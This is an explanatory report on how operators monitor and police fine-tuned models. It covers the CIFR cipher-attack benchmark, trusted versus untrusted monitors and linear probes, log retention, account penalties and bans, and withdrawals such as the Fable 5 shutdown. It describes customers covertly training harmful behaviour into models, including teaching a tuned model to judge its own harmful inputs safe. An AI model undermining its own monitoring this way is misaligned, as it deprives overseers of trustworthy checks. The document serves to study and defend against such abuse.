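*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compared these kinds of monitor on a benchmark called CIFR. The researchers tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on different datasets. Six of the resulting models were harmless, with training data that included general conversation, protein science and exam questions. The researchers added 57 more harmless models, each tuned on a single exam subject. Seven models were harmful and had been tuned on disguised harmful data.

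The seven harmful models were tested only on harmful prompts, so a monitor's accuracy on those prompts is its detection rate. The averages below weight each model equally.

| Monitor | Average detection rate | Rate on its worst model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.03% | 0% |
| A separate Claude model | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| The tuned model judging its own input | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Linear probe | 99.4% | 96.8% |

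The moderation tool was almost useless, although operators use similar classifiers to screen training files. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet caught everything on five of the harmful models but did badly on the other two.

The probe's average across the seven models slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers trained it partly on activations from four of them, though they tested it on different prompts. It still did very well on the three models that were new to it, catching 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful prompts, an average of 98.5%.

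The false positive rates are less clear. The researchers call them "low to moderate" and report that the probe had a higher detection rate than the other monitors at every false positive rate they plotted. Its accuracy on the harmless models was at least 99.6%, but the tests included both ordinary and harmful prompts, so this figure doesn't convert directly into a false positive rate.

The difference between a low and a moderate false positive rate matters because harmful cases are rare, as they are in audits. If 100 of a million prompts were harmful and a probe caught 99 of them, one flag in 11 would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one in 102 at 1%. An operator might accept the higher rate if each flag only sent the prompt to a second automatic check, but not if a person had to read every flagged prompt.

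### Which monitor to trust

Customers choose the tuned model's training data, so a dishonest one could teach the model to call harmful requests safe. The CIFR researchers therefore class the tuned model as an untrusted monitor, even though it understands whatever the customer has taught it. A separate model that the customer has never trained is a trusted monitor. It may misunderstand an exchange, but the customer's training data can't have altered its judgment.

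In the benchmark, the untrusted monitor did better on average than the trusted one. This is weak evidence for relying on the untrusted monitor, since the harmful training data was not designed to corrupt the model's judgment of its own inputs. The probe falls between the two in trustworthiness, because the operator trains it and keeps it out of the customer's reach, but it reads activations that the customer's data helped shape. The researchers did not test it against customers who adapt to it. An operator could reasonably run the probe on all traffic and use a separate model for a second opinion on uncertain cases.

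The researchers also found that no single probe captures everything in the activations that marks a prompt as harmful. After training one, they removed the pattern it used and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. An operator could use several probes together, because one may catch a harmful prompt that another misses.

### Other kinds of harm and other models

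CIFR tests whether a monitor detects harmful requests to models that a customer has deliberately corrupted. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover all harmful behavior. If the insurer's model puts a claimant's medical details in a letter to a neighbor, both the request and the letter may look like routine claims work. A probe trained to recognize requests for help with crimes would probably not flag either. To catch this failure, the operator or the insurer would have to compare the details in the letter with the recipient's identity.

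Probes can also lose accuracy when the model or its inputs change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers have usually tested such monitors on the model they were built for, while operators routinely update and fine-tune models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) offers fairly encouraging evidence for reusing a base model's probe on models trained from it. But a probe's scores can all shift up or down while still ranking prompts correctly, so a fixed threshold flags too many prompts or too few. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines failures of this kind. An operator would therefore need to recheck the threshold on tuned models as well as the base model.

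The Gemini researchers built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. An insurer that pastes a 60-page claim file into each prompt could cause the same failure without meaning any harm.

### Blocking at once and finding a pattern later

A filter or probe checks one exchange at a time, but some misuse is detectable only across many exchanges. Suppose a thief with the insurer's password uses the insurer's model to write to 5,000 claimants, asking each to confirm their bank details. Each letter could pass for a real one. The operator might notice the sudden rise in traffic, the odd hours and the repeated request, but only if it has kept some record of earlier exchanges.

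Weak signals become useful when an operator adds them up. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest customer's prompts and 3% of a dishonest customer's. A single flag is weak evidence of which customer sent the prompt. But if the operator investigates accounts with at least 20 flags in 1,000 prompts, it will pick out about 98% of the dishonest accounts and only 0.3% of the honest ones. Real flags tend to cluster, as they do in training files, so the two groups would be harder to tell apart in practice.

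The operator needs only a count of flags for this, but usually needs the text as well to find out what an account was doing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, analyzing each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts.

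Blocking a harmful answer prevents the harm it could cause. Analyzing the answer later is too late for that, but it can justify action against the account responsible.

### What operators store and review

Amazon's Bedrock service stores traffic under different rules for different models. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores the traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS does not pass the stored text to the models' developers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same kind of requirement to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, on every platform that offers it.

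AWS enforces the rule through an account setting. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock rejects requests to any model that requires storage if the customer has chosen zero retention. The customer must explicitly permit review before using Fable 5.

Google Cloud has a similar division. Its policy *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows it to store prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag them as suspicious, and authorized employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Google calls "Advanced AI", it stores all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

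When Microsoft detects signs of recurring abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Other AI models usually review the sample first, without storing the text, and employees step in if necessary. Employees based in Europe handle the European cases. OpenAI monitors more broadly by default, keeping abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days across every feature of its programming interface.

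### Whether the rules reach tuned models

The Bedrock storage rules do not mention tuned models, so whether they cover a tuned model depends on which base models they name. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama models. None of these appears in the rules, and AWS says nothing has changed for Claude models older than Fable 5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) adds Qwen3 32B, which the rules do not mention, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they explicitly exempt.

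Under these published rules, AWS does not keep a 30-day record of traffic to any of the models it lists for tuning. It may still run automated abuse detection on these models, since it reserves the right to do so across Bedrock.

| Operator | Main storage rule | Does it cover tuned models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs for all features, up to 30 days | Very probably, since using a tuned model is one of those features |
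| Microsoft | Samples of suspicious traffic, for human review | Probably, since Microsoft uses the same product name for base and tuned models |
| AWS | Flagged or all traffic for named models, up to 30 days | None of the tunable models listed above is subject to it |
| Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Probably for tuned Gemini models, though the policy doesn't mention them |

AWS and Google Cloud thus keep the fullest records for the newest and most capable models, which customers generally can't fine-tune. This makes sense if the main worry is what a model can do. But a tuned model may have lost some of its refusals, which an operator would find hard to detect without a record of its use.

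### Customers who want nothing kept

Many organizations have legal or contractual reasons to refuse any storage of their data. The insurer may have promised claimants that no outside company will store their medical details, and a bank or law firm may have strict rules about who can read its files.

This conflict became public in June 2026, when Bedrock first offered Claude Fable 5. Customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, and people could review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and developers. A healthcare user said their organization had the contract it needed to share patient data with AWS, but not one with Anthropic. AWS now stores and reviews the data itself.

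Operators can exempt some customers from data storage and human review, but they lose information by doing so. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of both, and warns that its abuse detection may then be less accurate. Real-time checks can continue because they don't need to keep the text. Anthropic, for example, still runs its real-time classifiers for customers to whom it has granted zero retention.

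Fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep nothing. OpenAI lists training files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero retention and keeps both until the customer deletes them. Zero retention can cover the insurer's later prompts, but the operator has to keep the tuned weights for as long as the insurer wants to use the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compromises that leave the records with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across stored interactions. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer can see the details. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier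 Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes the logs and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

The second arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If somebody steals the insurer's password, the insurer wants to know and can best recognize letters it didn't write. The arrangement works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's system is stronger in that case because OpenAI also receives the alert, though it would have to judge the customer without reading the text. For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models, after written notice, and to store and read the content that its classifiers flag.

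## Action against accounts

A filter can stop one harmful answer, but the person who asked for it can try again. When monitoring finds serious or repeated misuse, the operator can act against the account behind it. The operator has to decide whom to penalize and how sure it needs to be before acting. Suspending the insurer's whole account over one user who misused the model would stop the misuse, but it would also stop all of the insurer's claims letters.

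### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI documents its penalties in most detail for its newer models. The penalties don't follow a fixed order, and OpenAI doesn't always give a warning first.

| Penalty | What leads to it | Who is affected | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks on every request | Many recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that look risky | The account, which gets slower answers | It lapses once activity returns to normal |
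| Error message and warning email | Repeated high-risk requests | The organization | The high-risk requests stop |
| Block on one end user | A violation that OpenAI is highly confident about | That end user | OpenAI cannot currently lift it |
| Temporary suspension | Suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold | One end user or the whole organization | After seven days, or sooner on appeal |
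| Loss of GPT-5 | High-risk requests that continue after the warning, usually for seven days | The whole organization | OpenAI gives no end date |
| Closed account | Serious or repeated violations | The account holder | Only through a successful appeal |

The extra checks are more a precaution than a penalty, since OpenAI tells customers that the notice does not mean the company has found a violation. But once an account triggers the checks, they can apply to all its requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

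The warning period gives customers about a week to find the cause before their organization loses access to GPT-5. Dishonest customers get that week too, which may be why OpenAI also reserves the right to limit access or block an account over suspicious activity.

People make at least some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers examine a flagged ChatGPT conversation and the user's earlier behavior, then dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user. They need the context because many suspicious requests could be innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website.

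### One end user among thousands

Suppose the insurer puts its tuned model behind a chat assistant for 2,000 claimants. All their prompts reach the operator through the insurer's account, so the operator can't tell whether 30 suspicious prompts came from 30 people or from one.

A safety identifier solves this problem. It is a string of characters that the insurer attaches to each request, and it stays the same for each claimant. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the claimant's username or email address, or running it through a function that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then link a claimant's requests to each other without receiving the claimant's name.

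The operator gets much clearer feedback when each claimant has a separate identifier. If an insurer's 2,000 claimants each send 10 prompts a week and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the prompts, the insurer's account collects about 200 false flags a week. If one claimant then sends 50 prompts and the classifier flags 30, the weekly total rises to about 230, a level it would reach by chance in about one week in 50. With separate identifiers, the operator sees that one claimant got 30 flags in 50 prompts, which an innocent user would almost never get.

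Identifiers also let the operator narrow the penalty. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization, and it does not promise the same review and warnings.

Customers with many users are at the greatest risk of having one who misuses the model. If each end user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it, the insurer, with 2,000 claimants, has an 86% chance (1 − 0.999^2000) of having at least one who does. OpenAI still leaves safety identifiers optional.

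The system depends heavily on the customer. OpenAI blocks only an identifier, and asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts on their services. It advises customers to make users log in, and says requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. If the insurer let people chat without logging in, it could identify only the session, and a block would presumably end with the session. A dishonest customer could also send meaningless identifiers, so identifiers work best against dishonest users of an honest customer's service.

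### Penalties and tuned models

OpenAI's most detailed rules don't clearly apply to the models its customers fine-tune. OpenAI describes the warning email and the seven-day limit for requests to GPT-5, and the temporary suspensions for models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The only OpenAI models customers can still fine-tune are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

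OpenAI does not make clear whether it blocks end users from all its models or only from GPT-5. It says that it completely blocks the identifier from its models, but also that the error appears on future GPT-5 requests. If the block covers only GPT-5, a blocked claimant could still use the insurer's tuned GPT-4.1.

OpenAI doesn't see the prompts sent to GPT-5 models that customers tune through Microsoft, so it can't count flags, and Microsoft has to handle enforcement.

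OpenAI's general account rules almost certainly cover tuned models. OpenAI can warn a customer, suspend an account or close it for violating its usage policies or terms, and it makes no exception for tuned models. In the forum thread *Advanced spelling/grammar check with fine-tuned gpt models*, one member warned a developer that the terms don't change with fine-tuning and that violations can lead to suspension, though this is a user's opinion, not company policy.

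A customer with a tuned model loses more when its account is closed, because it has no copy of the weights. A customer banned by OpenAI could not get around the ban by opening a new account and training another model, because the fine-tuning service no longer accepts new customers. The wind-down of the service has therefore made these bans unusually durable, though probably not by design.

### Making a ban last

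If a service still accepts new users, someone who has been banned can return under a new name unless the operator recognizes them. OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To do this, it needs evidence that links the accounts to each other or to activity elsewhere. In one 2025 case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

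Identity documents provide a firmer link. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID in April 2025 from organizations that wanted its advanced models. At first, each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organization and may lose access by attempting more. OpenAI may also request a selfie to compare with the photo on the ID. For a business, it may check the legal name, address and registration number against official records.

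OpenAI requires these checks only for certain products and models, so they don't help elsewhere. A customer that fails them keeps whatever access it already had. Company records can show that the insurer exists and that somebody had authority to act for it, but they can't show who is using the account, so verification doesn't stop someone with a stolen password.

Approved-access programs require the operator to know who a person is and what they do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is one such program, for people doing authorized security work. An approval at its "Daybreak Blue" level covers only a particular person or service, organization, project, model and product. The specialist models at the "Daybreak Red" level require a separate approval, for which proof of identity is not enough. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the network addresses its requests will come from.

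Under such a program, everyone starts without access, so the operator doesn't have to identify banned people among newcomers. But it has to judge whether an applicant's work is legitimate, which is harder than checking a passport. Microsoft's approval step for fine-tuning GPT-5 is the nearest equivalent for fine-tuned models.

### OpenAI's threat reports

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that had broken its rules. Most of the cases in its recent reports involve ChatGPT accounts, not customers who build their own software on its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes one such customer, whom OpenAI banned along with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The people behind them ran a romance scam, very likely from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed men on to human scammers.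 OpenAI believes the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its main evidence is what the scammers wrote.

There appears to be no published case of an operator banning an account for misusing a fine-tuned model. Such misuse may be rare, since far fewer people fine-tune models than use ChatGPT. It may also go undetected, or go unmentioned because OpenAI usually refers only to "ChatGPT" or "our models" in these reports. The published cases are therefore indirect evidence about fine-tuning services, but they give some idea of how an operator finds misuse and how much a ban achieves.

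Several investigations started with information from outside OpenAI. Following a lead from Meta, investigators found an account, likely in Russia, that was being used to write articles about African politics. A lead from WhatsApp exposed the Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts on social media. A messaging company can see strangers receiving the message that an operator sees a scammer drafting. If a thief used the insurer's model to ask claimants for their bank details, the claimants or their banks might well notice before the operator did.

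Some banned users come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it reported banning new accounts that were trying to continue the operation. It has also found that scammers very often start again after a ban with some of their habits changed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how people in countries where OpenAI offers no service have also disguised their location to get accounts. OpenAI can report only the returns it detects, so these cases don't show how often a ban works.

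Banning accounts one at a time is also a slow way to stop a large campaign. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, which generally means training another model on its answers. To stop a campaign of that size, the operator has to find what the accounts have in common.

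A ban applies only to one company's models, and some groups use models from several companies. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and later connected the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. The user's other reports described operations that ran Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, where no operator could ban them.

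Even when a ban holds, it may stop only a small part of the activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian group that ran a fake research center in Latin America. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it creating campaign material with the model. The ban therefore probably disrupted the group's internal reporting more than its propaganda. The investigation may have been more useful than the ban, because OpenAI learned from the reports how the operation worked and shared information with the authorities.

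### Mistaken suspensions and stolen keys

A customer's software gets access to a model by sending an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. The operator knows which account the key belongs to, but can't tell from the key alone who is using it.

*Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post by alabunskiy on OpenAI's forum, reported that OpenAI had closed a company's account over an alleged child-safety violation. According to the post, the company used the account only for three small demonstrations on its website and suspected that somebody had stolen a key. It asked OpenAI questions after a first warning in April but got no answer. OpenAI later rejected its appeal with a standard reply that didn't explain what it had found. Someone who replied to the post offered to look into the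 case.

This is the company's version of a single dispute, and outsiders can't verify it, but the situation it describes is plausible. If a stolen key caused the misuse, the operator or the customer can end it by revoking that key, and the rest of the account can keep working. OpenAI treats restrictions for unauthorized access separately from safety suspensions, but it has to recognize the theft first.

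Small errors can also cause an identity check to fail. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the physical card. OpenAI rejected it, and the organization could not try again. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not give further details about a decision. If the insurer's office manager made the same mistake, the insurer could keep its existing access but might be unable to use any model that requires verification.

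Developers also object to being penalized for what their users do. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, one complained that OpenAI can ban a developer over user requests that OpenAI's own model answered. The developer wanted the model to refuse those requests instead. Refusals can't fully replace penalties, because some misuse consists of requests that look harmless one at a time. Still, a developer can hardly be expected to block a request that the model operator's own safeguards let through.

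### Secrecy, speed and reasons

An operator has good reason to act quickly if a thief is writing to 5,000 claimants, and to explain little, because a detailed explanation would help a scammer avoid detection next time. The insurer has equally good reason to want an explanation. Its letters have stopped, and it can't revoke the right key or find the right employee without knowing what happened.

The operator could tell the customer much of what it needs to know without revealing how its detection works. When customers appeal, OpenAI asks them for the dates of any suspected unauthorized access, but OpenAI is often better placed to supply those dates because it has records of the traffic. If it told the insurer which key sent the requests, when, and which policy category they fell under, the insurer could check this against its own records. None of those facts would reveal a classifier's threshold.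 The operator might still have to withhold them during a police investigation or when it suspects the customer itself.

An operator can more easily justify acting quickly when it can undo the action. Suspending an account for a few hours based on an automatic flag does limited harm if a person reviews the suspension the same day. Closing an account requires stronger evidence and, on appeal, a reviewer who took no part in the original decision. OpenAI says that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but doesn't say whether a different person does so. The documents that describe the process also don't include the number of appeals or how many succeed. A high rate of reversals would be a clear sign of trouble, although these figures would not give the true error rate, since some wronged customers give up and some guilty ones appeal.

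End users are in a weaker position than customers to appeal. A claimant whom OpenAI blocks by mistake through a safety identifier may have no OpenAI account and receive no notice from OpenAI. The notices go to the insurer, which would have to spot the mistake and raise it for the claimant. Even if OpenAI agreed, the block might remain, because OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

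## Withdrawing a tuned model, a base model or access

Suspending an account stops one customer but leaves the model running for everyone else. If the model is at fault, the operator can withdraw it. The operator can also end a customer's contract without alleging a specific misuse, for example because a rival has bought that customer.

| What the operator withdraws | Who loses access | How fast it works | Whether the operator can undo it |
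|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | One customer and its users | Probably within minutes | Yes, while it keeps the tuned weights |
| A base model and everything tuned from it | Every customer of those models | Usually after months of notice | Yes, while it keeps the weights, but it seldom has a reason to |
| One customer's contract | The customer and the users of its product | As fast as the contract allows (OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days) | Yes, by making a new agreement |
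| A model, for everyone | All customers on all platforms | By the next day for Anthropic's Fable 5 | Yes (Fable 5 returned after 19 days) |

The Cursor and Fable 5 cases did not involve fine-tuning, but they show how much an operator can do because it hosts the model.

### Switching off one tuned model

Suppose the insurer's model has been in use for two months when somebody discovers that it discloses claimants' medical details to neighbors. The operator can refuse all requests to that model's identifier. The insurer then has to write its letters by hand or use another model, but no other customer is affected.

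OpenAI's deployment gate already relies on a switch like this, because a customer can't use a tuned model until OpenAI enables it. Disabling the model again should be just as simple. If the operator keeps the weights, it can switch the model back on once there is a fix. If the operator deletes them, the insurer has to train a replacement, and OpenAI will take no new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027.

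Switching off a single model identifier may not be enough. OpenAI keeps up to three checkpoints from a job, and a customer can use one tuned model as the starting point for another. The checkpoints and any later models could disclose the same medical details. The operator therefore needs a record of which model came from which, and of other jobs that used the same training file.

### Notice before a base model retires

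OpenAI keeps tuned models available until it shuts down the base model. Its policy promises access until it "deprecates" the base model, but elsewhere OpenAI defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the retirement. Under that definition, a tuned model would stop working months before its base model. The dates in OpenAI's retirement list show that the policy refers to the shutdown.

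The minimum notice depends on the type of model.

| Type of model | Minimum notice from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialized variant, such as a chat or coding version | 3 months |
| Preview | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Any of these, if safety or compliance requires a faster retirement | As much as is reasonably possible |

OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than it promises. On April 22, 2026, it announced that it would shut down a preview model for operating computers, and it did so three months later.

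The safety exception matters because six months is far too long to leave a dangerous model running. But OpenAI sets no minimum notice for these cases and doesn't say which safety concerns qualify, so the insurer can't plan for an urgent retirement the way it can for an ordinary one.

Retiring a base model is also a poor way to deal with one bad tuned model, because it removes every harmless model tuned from the same base. It makes more sense when the base model itself has a fault that all the tuned versions may have inherited.

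An operator that trains adapters can't run them without the base model's weights, but it can keep the base model running only for customers who have tuned it. Microsoft does this for some models. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), tuned GPT-4.1 models will remain in service for a year after training ends.

Retiring a model doesn't have to destroy it either, and a company can withdraw a model from one group of users while keeping it available to another. OpenAI once withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it after users objected, according to rd's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT*. OpenAI withdrew it again on February 13, 2026, but developers could still use it through the programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

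### The removal of October 23, 2026

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire a group of models on October 23, giving customers six months' notice. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model identifiers. Six were for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older text models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI had scheduled the untuned versions of those two older models to close 25 days earlier, on September 28.

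Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported on October 27 that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on the scheduled date. This is direct evidence only for the base models. OpenAI very probably switched off the tuned versions too, because it had listed them for the same day and Digital Matters found the schedule unchanged two weeks beforehand.

Customers with tuned models had no simple replacement. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI at first recommended GPT-5 nano. A reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) explained that OpenAI was only suggesting where to send requests, since customers could not fine-tune GPT-5 nano. In June OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5 nano as well, on December 11. A customer who followed the original advice would have had to move again within seven weeks of the October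 shutdown.

Retraining on a model that was still open to tuning also gave customers little extra time. A customer who switched to a tuned GPT-4.1 mini on October 23 could use it for 83 days before that model's retirement on January 14, 2027. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from its programming interface on the same day.

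OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The insurer can do this with the letters it set aside for testing, but only while its tuned model still works. OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation platform to close on November 30, 2026, and directs customers to a separate tool called Promptfoo.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

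In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without notice. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
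| June 12 | A US government directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The directive barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Its other models stayed online. In the terms of the control loop, Anthropic lacked the feedback needed for a narrower action.

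Anthropic cut off access quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on June 13 that the company had disabled both models for all customers. Restoring access took longer because it depended on negotiations and new safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products first and promised to do the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

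The government acted on national security grounds after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave a different account. He wrote that the White House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company's chief executive had declined, according to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026).

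Anthropic later tested several less capable models for the abilities described in Amazon's report and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The test doesn't show whether there was a broader way around the safeguards, although Anthropic knew of none.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, Anthropic could also repair it for every user at once, without customers installing anything. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

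Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. The government could approve a list of named organizations for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was a public product whose users Anthropic could not easily identify. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

### Harm from an abrupt withdrawal

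Many of the people who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were using them to find and fix security flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* described what may be the same letter, in which executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. The signers had an interest in getting the models back, and the letter doesn't measure how many flaws went unfixed. Still, security work is often urgent, and defenders can't always wait 19 days to get a tool back.

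Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees, without a law or oversight, were choosing which companies could use a new model (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Customers can't prepare for this kind of decision the way they can for a model's published retirement date.

A tuned model would be harder to replace at short notice than Fable 5 was. Fable 5's users could send the same prompts to another model and usually get something useful. The insurer could do that too, but the other model would not have learned the insurer's letter format or house style. Writing those into a prompt and testing the results might take days, so it would help the insurer to prepare a fallback while its tuned model is still running.

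The operator can also reduce the damage. If the fault appears only in replies to people other than the claimant, the operator could block those replies and leave the rest of the service running while the insurer retrains the model. If nobody is sure how far the fault extends, switching the model off while somebody investigates would be safer.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that gives programmers a choice of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract supplying its models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff date of November 12. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor future models, including Astra.

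OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited two precedents involving Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. After Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk later admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that Astra's capabilities gave the company a greater responsibility to ensure that customers used the model properly.

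Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, answered that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), which quoted the reply, estimated that Cursor had about a million paying users. They would have lost its built-in OpenAI models over a dispute they had no part in.

Even after the cutoff, Cursor's users could still have connected the tool to OpenAI's models with their own API keys, at standard prices. OpenAI would then have dealt with each user through their own account instead of relying on Cursor to enforce its terms. This would have been less convenient for programmers, but it fits OpenAI's stated concern about SpaceX better than a ban on using its models in Cursor would have.

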